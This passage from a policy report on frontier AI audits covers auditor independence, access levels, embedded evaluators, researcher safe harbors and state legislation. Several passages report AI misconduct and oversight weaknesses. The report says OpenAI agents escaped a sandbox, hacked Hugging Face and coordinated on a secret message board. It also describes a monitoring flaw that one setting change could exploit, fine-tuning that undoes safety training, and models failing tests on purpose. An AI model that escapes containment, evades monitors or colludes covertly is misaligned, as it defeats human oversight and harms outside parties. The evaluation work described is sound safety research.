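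An IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company, and must be free from its control when it reaches conclusions. A contract could support this by forbidding the developer to edit the findings. But the act doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. An IVO that earned 80% of its revenue from a single developer could be afraid to criticize it, even if the developer had no control over the findings. The agency could address this in its designation criteria, which must cover financial relationships that might affect an IVO's judgment.

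The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has different rules for its two kinds of examiner. Compliance auditors would face the same ban on financial interests as in Illinois. For IVOs, the under secretary of commerce would write rules on conflicts of interest. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The under secretary would have to decide how much fee income is acceptable, since IVOs would work for AI developers but have to be independent of the AI industry. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the yearly federal report on the IVO market would recommend ways to preserve that independence.

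### Jobs with the audited company

An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to criticize it, and frontier developers can pay far more than most audit firms. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier versions would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends, and the hope of a job could still influence the audit.

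The final act does keep a restriction on people who move from the audited company to the audit firm. The firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had a major part in the matters under audit. Someone who ran a developer's biological tests until June could not audit those tests in December, but a former member of its sales team probably could.

Illinois has neither rule. Its auditors have to disclose conflicts, but they can negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit unless their own firm forbids it.

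### Taking the choice away from the developer

Having an agency assign auditors would deal with the conflict of interest most directly, because a strict auditor would be as likely to get work as a lenient one. Gujarat adopted this reform permanently. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither regulators nor auditors can influence who audits a plant. The plants pay a fixed cost, so a company can still pay for its audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the price.

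A simple lottery would suit frontier AI less well because it might assign a developer an auditor with no expertise in biological weapons, or one that also advises a competitor. An agency could instead choose at random from firms it had found competent and free of conflicts with that developer. Illinois would first have to approve a list of auditors. California could use its designated IVOs once it has some, but few companies would volunteer to be examined by an IVO they could not choose.

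Assignments would also have to last longer than a year if auditors need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for financial audits for this reason. A legislature that did not want to assign auditors could let the developer choose one for a fixed term, such as three years, and require the state's agreement to dismiss the auditor early. The auditor could then write a harsh report in the first year without losing the next two years' fees. It would still have reason to be lenient near the end of the term if the developer could renew the contract.

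### Changing where the money comes from

In its June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic suggested government funding or "arranging pooled funding" for evaluators, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. Under a pool, several developers would pay into a common fund that would pay the evaluators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted Anthropic's suggestion in its analysis of SB 813.

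The same proposal would have each developer engage its own evaluator. That would undo much of the benefit of pooled funding, because evaluators would still compete to be chosen by developers, whoever paid them. Duflo and colleagues likewise argue that plants in Gujarat would still have shopped for favourable auditors if only the source of the money had changed. Pooled funding would better protect evaluators' independence if an agency also assigned them.

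Illinois already has part of what a pool would need. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the state emergency management agency charges each large developer a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law. Legislators could amend the act to have the agency also collect audit fees and pay the auditors. If there were six developers and each annual audit cost $1 million, the agency would collect $6 million a year. The developers would pay about as much as under the present law, but the agency would be the auditors' client.

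Funding audits from general taxes would separate auditors from the industry more completely, but taxpayers would bear a cost that developers can easily afford, and the audits would be exposed to budget cuts. A levy on developers is better if the law protects the agency from pressure by the companies that fund it.

### Rotation, waiting periods and re-checks

Rotation forces a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. It can stop an auditor from growing too close to a client, and the new auditor may notice what the old one missed. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit before the experiment, and false reporting was still common. An auditor who leaves one client needs another, and is more likely to find one with a reputation for leniency. Rotation is expensive if each new auditor has to spend months learning the company, and it achieves little if only two or three firms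 can do the work.

Waiting periods between jobs, often called cooling-off periods, cost the state little money but burden the people they cover. A 12-month ban on joining an audited developer could discourage good researchers from becoming auditors, especially if their firm audits most of the industry. Applying the ban only to the lead auditor and others who shape the conclusions would keep most of the benefit.

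Neither Illinois nor California requires a second examiner to repeat any of an auditor's work. This is a serious omission, because re-checks can reveal that an auditor is lenient before an accident happens. For an AI audit, the second examiner could rerun a few of the tests and compare a sample of the auditor's findings with the developer's records. Repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit might cost around $200,000, plus the time needed to learn the company's systems. The state would have to choose the sample, since a developer or auditor would be tempted to offer its best work. The second examiner would also need security as good as the auditor's, because more people would see the developer's secrets.

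Re-checks would be a sensible first reform, since they would still be useful if legislators let developers choose their auditors. They would be more effective if the state could also bar an auditor from future audits. Without that penalty, an auditor might accept a small risk of embarrassment in return for a steady supply of clients.

### Independence in a small field

The main practical objection to strict separation is that too few qualified people would count as independent. *The Auditor*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the federal proposal, argues that "the competence to verify is the competence to produce", so every qualified examiner either came from an AI developer or could work at one. This overstates the problem for compliance audits, which need less technical knowledge, but it fairly describes the specialists who test frontier models. A rule that excluded everyone with past ties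 to the industry would exclude many of the best of them.

Legislators can treat an auditor's past ties to a developer differently from current interests in it. Someone who left a developer three years ago and sold all their shares has much less to gain from a favorable report than someone who still holds $2 million of its stock. A law could ban auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit or negotiating a job with it, while letting former employees work on an audit after a year away. It could also let people with recent ties to the developer explain technical matters to the audit team, but not write or sign its conclusions.

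A shortage of qualified auditors is a weaker argument for letting the developer choose the firm. If only three firms are competent to audit a developer, an agency can choose among them as easily as the developer can.

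## Giving auditors and outside researchers access

Even an independent auditor depends on the developer for evidence. Access ranges from using the product as any customer would to reading internal records and questioning staff. Deeper access lets an auditor answer harder questions but exposes more of the developer's secrets.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that later proposals use. An examiner with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access means full access to the model's workings, including its weights, and grey-box access means partial access to them. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

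The most limited form of access is public use, which lets anyone with an account test a product on the market. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two DeepSeek models in early 2025, done without the company's help. Public use shows what an ordinary customer can get a product to do, and it reveals little private information about the company because the company already sells the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since the results come from the system itself rather than a description of it.

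However, a public tester can't always tell which system produced a result. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. If a chatbot turns down a request, the tester may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

A developer can offer deeper query access through a private connection. The examiner may get unreleased versions, a higher query limit, and the model's probabilities for each possible next word. The examiner may also see the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This information helps explain results. For example, if a model fails a hacking exercise, its chain of thought may show whether it misunderstood the task or failed on purpose. Giving this access exposes the developer's unreleased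 products, along with reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model.

The examiner also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model on them. Brundage and colleagues write that companies often decline to promise not to do this, and recommend secure test environments that the developer can't monitor.

Query access is also of little use without enough time for testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the severe risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It predicts that evaluators with basic access and less time will find only obvious weaknesses. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely got more than a few weeks and often got only days.

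The next step is to give testers a version of the model without its safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model, which brings them closer to the worst case. This access is also dangerous, because anyone who stole an examiner's login could ask the model for the help that the safeguards exist to prevent. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that stolen login details are one of the most common ways attackers break into organizations.

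Access to the model's internals lets an examiner look for abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. One method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An examiner who can fine-tune the model can check whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. An examiner can also calculate which changes to a request push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing at wordings.

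The least developed method is to read the model's internal state. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by tailoring its answers to match their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for a pattern. With white-box access, a tester could check whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers. But researchers are still working out how to do this reliably for large models, so an audit that depended on it would be premature.

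The main danger of white-box access is that someone could copy the weights and run the model without the developer's protections. A developer can avoid handing over the weights by letting the examiner send programs to its servers, running them on the model there, and returning only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access. They caution that some results could still let a clever recipient reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to particular requests and someone else needs to rule on the objections.

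Documents such as release checklists, incident reports, minutes and the full results of internal tests show what the company knew and did. A compliance auditor needs these more than anything else, and an evaluator who knows what the company has already tested can spend the time on other tests. Giving access to these documents also exposes training methods, business plans and known security weaknesses.

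In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that two Claude models would sabotage the company's work. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence, and read an unredacted version of a safety document. Brundage and colleagues note that METR could therefore tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

Interviews show whether staff follow the written procedures and who can overrule whom. They are also the hardest kind of access to control, because people mention things that nobody planned to disclose. Charnock and colleagues add that visitors may overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of their review. An examiner can learn a lot about how engineers solve problems without taking any documents.

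An examiner may need some of these levels of access and not others. A compliance auditor may need hundreds of documents and a dozen interviews but no access to the model weights, while a specialist in biological weapons may need a helpful-only model but no meeting minutes.

Testing only an AI system's outputs leaves many questions open, as Casper and colleagues point out, but developers have sometimes argued that it is enough. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Giving more access is still difficult in practice, however, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to balance meaningful access against the risk of theft or misuse as an unsolved problem.

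### How much confidence each kind of audit gives

An audit opinion is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the auditor saw. In a January 2026 paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that assigns a duration and a kind of access to each of the four levels introduced earlier, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

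| Level | Time | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Well-hidden abilities; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's internals; unredacted safety documents; decision records; interviews in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
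| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

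To move from AAL-2 to AAL-3, auditors must be able to tell whether the company has hidden something. One method is compute accounting, in which auditors compare a company's computing power with its declared uses. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 3 million chip-days. If its declared projects account for 2.6 million, the auditor can ask how the company used the other 400,000. The method works only if the auditor can trust the chip count and the usage logs, which is why AAL-4 adds checks on the hardware.

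Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets. Their dates for AAL-3 (early 2027) and AAL-4 (late 2027) are much less certain. An audit at either of these levels could cost several million dollars a year.

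The scale would make audit reports easier to compare. The statement "We found no evidence of concealment" is weak evidence at AAL-1 but much stronger evidence at AAL-3. However, the paper assigns each level's degree of confidence by judgment and by comparison with other industries. It would be better to plant known faults in a company's records and measure how often audits at each level find them.

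### What the Illinois auditor may see

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to give its auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents. An auditor with the full text of a risk assessment can see whether the company redacted a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

The access clause does not mention the model, other computer systems or staff, and the act does not define "materials". A developer could argue that the word means only documents. An auditor could reply that the clause is open-ended and covers whatever the audit requires, which could include the model. For example, Section 10 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and if a developer claims that its model refuses to help with weapons, the most direct way to check is to ask the model for help.

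The auditor has an even stronger case for interviews, because its report must assess whether the company has given senior staff enough power to enforce the rules, which an organization chart can't show.

The clause can reasonably be read as letting the auditor use the model when needed to check a particular duty under Section 10. It gives much weaker support for an open-ended search for dangerous abilities, since the auditor does not have to judge how dangerous the model is. Nobody has tested either argument yet. A careful auditor will settle the question in its contract before starting work.

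The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove most of the doubt about access. It would give examiners access to the "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information" they reasonably need. The terms differ slightly for compliance auditors and IVOs.

| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
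| Staff and systems | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | Not mentioned | Timely | Timely, upon request |
| Developer's security rules | Must serve a listed purpose, such as protecting trade secrets | Same as Illinois | Must also be reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Limits on access | Report must describe the information reviewed | Same as Illinois | Report must describe any material limit |

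The duty to describe limits on access is valuable because it discourages developers from refusing access. If an IVO had to write that the company would not let it interview the head of security, readers would want to know why. An Illinois auditor could and should disclose the same refusal, but an accommodating auditor chosen by the developer may leave it out.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require an evaluator to judge the redactions in a risk report, which means reading the unredacted version. The company has since offered evaluators wider access than that. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. But Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary offer, whereas an Illinois auditor has a legal right to whatever the clause covers.

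### Limits on notes and copies

Illinois lets the developer impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These rules can include review on the company's premises, confidentiality requirements, and restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials.

Restrictions on access need not make an audit ineffective. Charnock and colleagues report that when the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable office and give the inspectors read-only access to its systems. An AI auditor working under similar conditions could easily establish that a company ran a test on March 3 and released the model on March 10. Analysing a million lines of logs would be harder, because the auditor would need to bring in its own software or trust the developer's.

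If a ban on keeping materials leaves the auditor with no copies and few notes, nobody can check its work after a disaster, and a second examiner would have to start again. California's ten-year record-keeping rule for registered auditors avoids this problem, but it may not apply to an Illinois audit. The developer and auditor could instead have a neutral party hold the notes under seal, which Charnock and colleagues mention as one way to limit what auditors take off site.

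Developers also worry about what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to wait before joining one of the developer's competitors. Unlike the job restrictions discussed earlier, this one would protect the developer's secrets. If the rule were strict enough, an evaluator might be a smaller risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

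A developer might also fear that a frank audit report will help people sue it, and so give the auditor as little information as possible. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report its security consultant had written. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests when state officials hold them. The exemption keeps them from reporters and competitors, but does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to produce them.

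### Outside evaluations in 2026

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested models through a remote connection shortly before release. In March 2026, a METR staff member instead spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents as they carry out tasks on its computers. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first assessment of its kind at a frontier developer.

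The METR evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only query the model could not have found it. But one person examined only part of one system, so the exercise could not show that the rest of Anthropic's monitoring worked.

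In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two groups' report as a 91-page analysis, published on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. The analysis focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to work together. OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. OpenAI's account also covers what happened before the attack and in the days that followed, so readers have to rely on the company for those periods.

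The investigators also could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues explain. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site helped, because the investigators could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate.

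Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the same accident to argue against testing only the final version of a model. This is a strong argument for earlier access, because the models attacked Hugging Face during development, long before anyone would have tested a finished product.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Evaluators with this access are called "embedded". The following month, Anthropic began giving a team from METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR will publish its risk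 assessments and takes no payment for this kind of work.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six at the company for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over the models themselves or their successors. The team will examine training, evaluations and OpenAI's own use of its models.

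Apollo's access is "scoped", meaning it covers agreed areas. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. However, OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so even if Apollo finds nothing wrong, readers will at least be able to learn which areas it was not allowed to examine.

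Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of embedding evaluators with developers. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they argue that embedded evaluators still work on the developer's terms, and that making this normal would narrow outside evaluation to what developers need. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, wants to know how the system performs with the hospital's own patients and staff. An evaluator at the developer's office can't tell it that, and the hospital seldom gets the information it would need to find out for itself.

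Both points are fair, but the second is a reason to do more kinds of evaluation, not to keep evaluators out of developers' offices. Control is the more pressing problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant every request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should tell the evaluator. They also mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress a bad result. The two parties probably won't rule out such a clause themselves, but a law could.

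### Researchers whom no company has hired

Some tests work only if the company doesn't know about them. For example, an auditor might want to find out whether a developer notices when a criminal splits a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Testing this from special accounts provided by the developer would show little about whether it would notice a real criminal. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that testing this kind of safeguard depends less on deeper access than on protection for researchers who have to break a company's terms of use.

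*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists loss of access and legal threats among the risks outside researchers currently face when they probe a company's models. For example, a university researcher might want to test whether a chatbot will help a stalker find someone's home address. She plans to send 500 versions of the request, but after 60, the company's automated system flags them as abuse and closes her account. She can't finish the study or check later whether the company fixed any fault she found. If she publishes what she has, the company could threaten to sue her for breaking its terms.

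*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researcher followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to close the researcher's account for doing such research.

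The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their "sole discretion", according to Longpre and colleagues. A company with that power could protect researchers who find minor faults but not those who find embarrassing ones. A university or an independent panel could make the decision instead.

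In 2025, the California working group recommended legal protection for good-faith testing. This would go further than a company's promise, because a legislature can bind companies that would not offer it voluntarily.

One objection is that a safe harbor would also shield people who want to misuse a model. A criminal who asks for malicious code could claim to be a researcher, and the requests would look the same. Account bans are one of the few ways a company can stop misuse while it is happening, which a court case months later cannot do.

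The legal half of the proposal is easier to defend against this objection because it protects testing and reporting a flaw. Someone who used the malicious code on a real victim would not be protected. The technical half is riskier because the company has to keep the account open before anyone knows what the user will do. The company could reduce that risk by having researchers register before they begin, but registration would alert it to tests that need to be secret. To avoid this, an independent panel could keep the register and confirm a researcher's status only after a ban.

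The rules could also vary with the danger. A wrongly protected user who asks for home addresses might harm one person, whereas one who gets working instructions for a biological weapon could harm thousands. It could be reasonable to require researchers who study weapons to work in a supervised environment, even if that makes them less independent. Brundage and colleagues similarly call for "targeted" safe harbors that depend on following best practice and don't leave victims without anyone to hold liable.

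State legislators have so far focused on hired examiners. A November 2026 survey of state measures on independent verification by Kalkar and colleagues describes enacted laws in California, Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia, but mentions no safe harbor for independent researchers in any of them. A state could have protected researchers in another statute, such as one on computer crime, but these four laws were the natural place to do it. The Illinois law gives a right of access only to the auditor the developer retains, so a researcher without a contract has no right of access under it.

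## Getting an audit requirement through a legislature

Legislators in California and New York tried to require audits of frontier developers before Illinois did. Three of their bills contained an audit clause at some point in 2024 or 2025, but none of the clauses became law. No chamber voted down any of the bills, but California's governor vetoed one, and legislators removed the audit clause from the other two before the final votes.

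### California's SB 1047

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024. The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers of such models would have had to hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2026.

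Much of SB 1047's audit clause resembles the one Illinois later enacted. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials, assessed the developer's internal controls and reported any noncompliance. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report. But SB 1047 would also have penalized auditors who recklessly broke the audit rules, by up to $50,000 for a first violation. The Government Operations Agency was to write binding rules for audits by January 1, 2027, a year after the first audits were due to begin.

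SB 1047's auditors would also have had a broader and harder question to answer than those in Illinois, because the bill set a safety standard of its own. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, and it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. The audit covered compliance with both duties. Juniper, the invented developer in an earlier example, passed a compliance audit because it had followed its framework, even though the framework was weak. An SB 1047 auditor would have had to consider whether Juniper's threshold of 90% was reasonable.

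Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, quotes this part of his message. Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

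California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a passage in which Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted", but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

None of these passages mentions audits, and each objection would have applied equally to a bill without them. The veto is therefore weak evidence that Newsom opposed outside auditing. His stated reasons may not fully explain the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them but imposes much lighter duties, so SB 1047's heavier duties probably mattered as well as its threshold.

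### The audit clause in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on transparency. The July 8, 2025 version did not require developers to use outside assessors. A developer that did use them would have had to publish the results and disclose how much access the assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public.

On July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went further and added annual third-party audits of whether large developers had followed their own safety protocols. It presented the change as a way to carry out the California working group's advice on third-party assessment. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. It also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare small companies.

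California legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before they passed it. When Newsom signed the bill on September 29, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed incident reporting, whistleblower protection and civil penalties among its features, but did not mention audits. By then, the bill's revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection returned to the subject in its analysis of another bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). California had by then considered many audit clauses and enacted none. As a possible explanation, the committee quoted the four business groups' complaint that the auditing profession barely existed. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards, not a lack of interest in audits.

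That conclusion fits SB 53 poorly, because the committee had already given auditors more than four years to organize. If a shortage of auditors had been the only problem, legislators could have kept the 2030 date and written the missing rules in the meantime. Developers may simply not have wanted the duty. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that SB 53 became law after significant changes made at the urging of powerful AI developers, though it does not say that the audit clause was among those changes.

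### What New York's RAISE Act kept

Published accounts disagree about whether the RAISE Act still required audits when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed audits among the duties in the bill that legislators approved in June. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, says the signed law includes an annual independent audit. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says the final law has no audit requirement.

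The versions of the bill show that MultiState is right. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced on March 27, 2025, required annual audits in a clause that closely followed SB 1047. The duty would have begun 90 days after the bill became law. Legislators then amended the bill twice, on June 3 and June 9, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). The June 9 version, S6953-B, has no audit clause.

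The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), identifies the signed act as S6953B/A6453B. Kilpatrick cites an earlier version, A6453-A, which probably explains its mistake.

The New York State Senate's June 9 text also dropped a rule that would have made audits easier. The original bill required developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The June 9 text required only that a protocol enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act. A developer could satisfy this with a much vaguer protocol, and an auditor hired voluntarily would have less basis for judging the developer's conduct.

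The Assembly passed the RAISE Act 119–22 and the Senate passed it 58–1, based on the party breakdown in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the text. The audit requirement had already been removed, so these votes don't measure support for it. In their announcement, the sponsors complained that large technology companies had spent millions of dollars on lobbying. Lobbying may have contributed to the removal of the audit requirement, but this can't be confirmed from the votes or the text.

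Hochul then negotiated a further rewrite. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to City & State New York, she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word.

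The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement to describe precautions in detail, and a new state office to oversee developers. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a test based on computing costs that would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue. Legislators, not Hochul, had removed the audit requirement six months before this bargaining.

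Legislators introduced the RAISE Act amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its duties begin on January 1, 2027. The amendment replaced the whole RAISE article. The New York State Senate lists sections on transparency, reporting, disclosure and rulemaking in the new article, but none on audits. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's.

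### Sixteen days in Illinois

The Illinois audit law started as a bill with almost no content. Legislators filed SB 315 in January 2025 under the caption "BUSINESS-TECH", a kind of label that Illinois uses for placeholder bills, and it stalled that April. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, revived it a year later with four amendments. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows how quickly it then moved:

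- **May 11, 2026:** Edly-Allen filed the first amendment.
- **May 21:** the Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill 52–5. It reached the House the same day.
- **May 26:** the House Executive Committee approved it 12–0.
- **May 27:** the House passed it 110–0.

Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the act on July 6. Rep. Daniel Didech, also a Democrat, led the bill in the House. Eleven Republicans joined as sponsors, some of them after the final vote.

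Opposition in the legislature was slight. Five senators voted against the bill. On May 25, twenty-nine House members opposed suspending a procedural rule to let the bill advance, but nobody in the House voted against the bill itself two days later. Those members may have objected more to the haste than to the contents. Any opposition from trade groups changed few votes.

Illinois added an audit requirement to rules that the largest developers already had to follow in California. Most of the bill's text was therefore familiar to legislators and companies, and much of the argument over what a frontier law should contain was over.

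Legislators also postponed the audits until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives the field time to prepare, which was also the California committee's reason for its much longer delay in SB 53.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. MultiState says an important participant in the debate had "a sudden change of heart" and backed the effort in Illinois. This was probably OpenAI, which MultiState says endorsed the shared state template. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states adopt matching rules that become a national standard in practice.

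Matching rules help a company because it can write one framework and one set of reports for every state. That explains why OpenAI would support the template, but not why it would accept an audit that neither of the other two states required. The company may have judged that an annual compliance audit was a small concession in exchange for rules it otherwise found acceptable.

### Two California bills about auditors

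California's next attempt, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, focused on the auditors. It originally offered developers legal protection for getting their models certified. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time, according to the digests of each version on CalMatters. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

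By January 2026, McNerney had replaced this with a state commission that would designate IVOs, and had dropped the presumption. The Senate passed the commission version 31–7. In June he also tasked the commission with writing two levels of safety standards, a minimum for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice.

The California Chamber of Commerce doubted the commission's expertise and asked whether its standards would be advisory or binding, and whether it would have to follow the usual procedures for public comment and court review. Encode, an advocacy group that wanted the bill strengthened, asked that legislators appoint some of the commissioners. The Assembly privacy committee accepted Encode's request and suggested using working groups to bring in more expertise.

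On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and the duty to write standards. The final bill assigned an existing agency to designate IVOs and made their use explicitly voluntary. The Senate approved these changes 37–0 on August 30, according to GovBuddy, so the bill no longer had any recorded opponents there. The legal benefit for developers had shrunk from a presumption of reasonable care to a rule that an audit is relevant evidence.

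Some of the industry still objected. Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter the trade group sent the day after the amendments, welcomed the removal of the commission but argued that the evidence rule could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. If two companies were sued over similar injuries and only one could show the court an audit, the other's lawyers would probably advise it to get one next time. The alliance wanted the bill to state that nobody could use the absence of an audit to prove negligence, but legislators did not add that protection.

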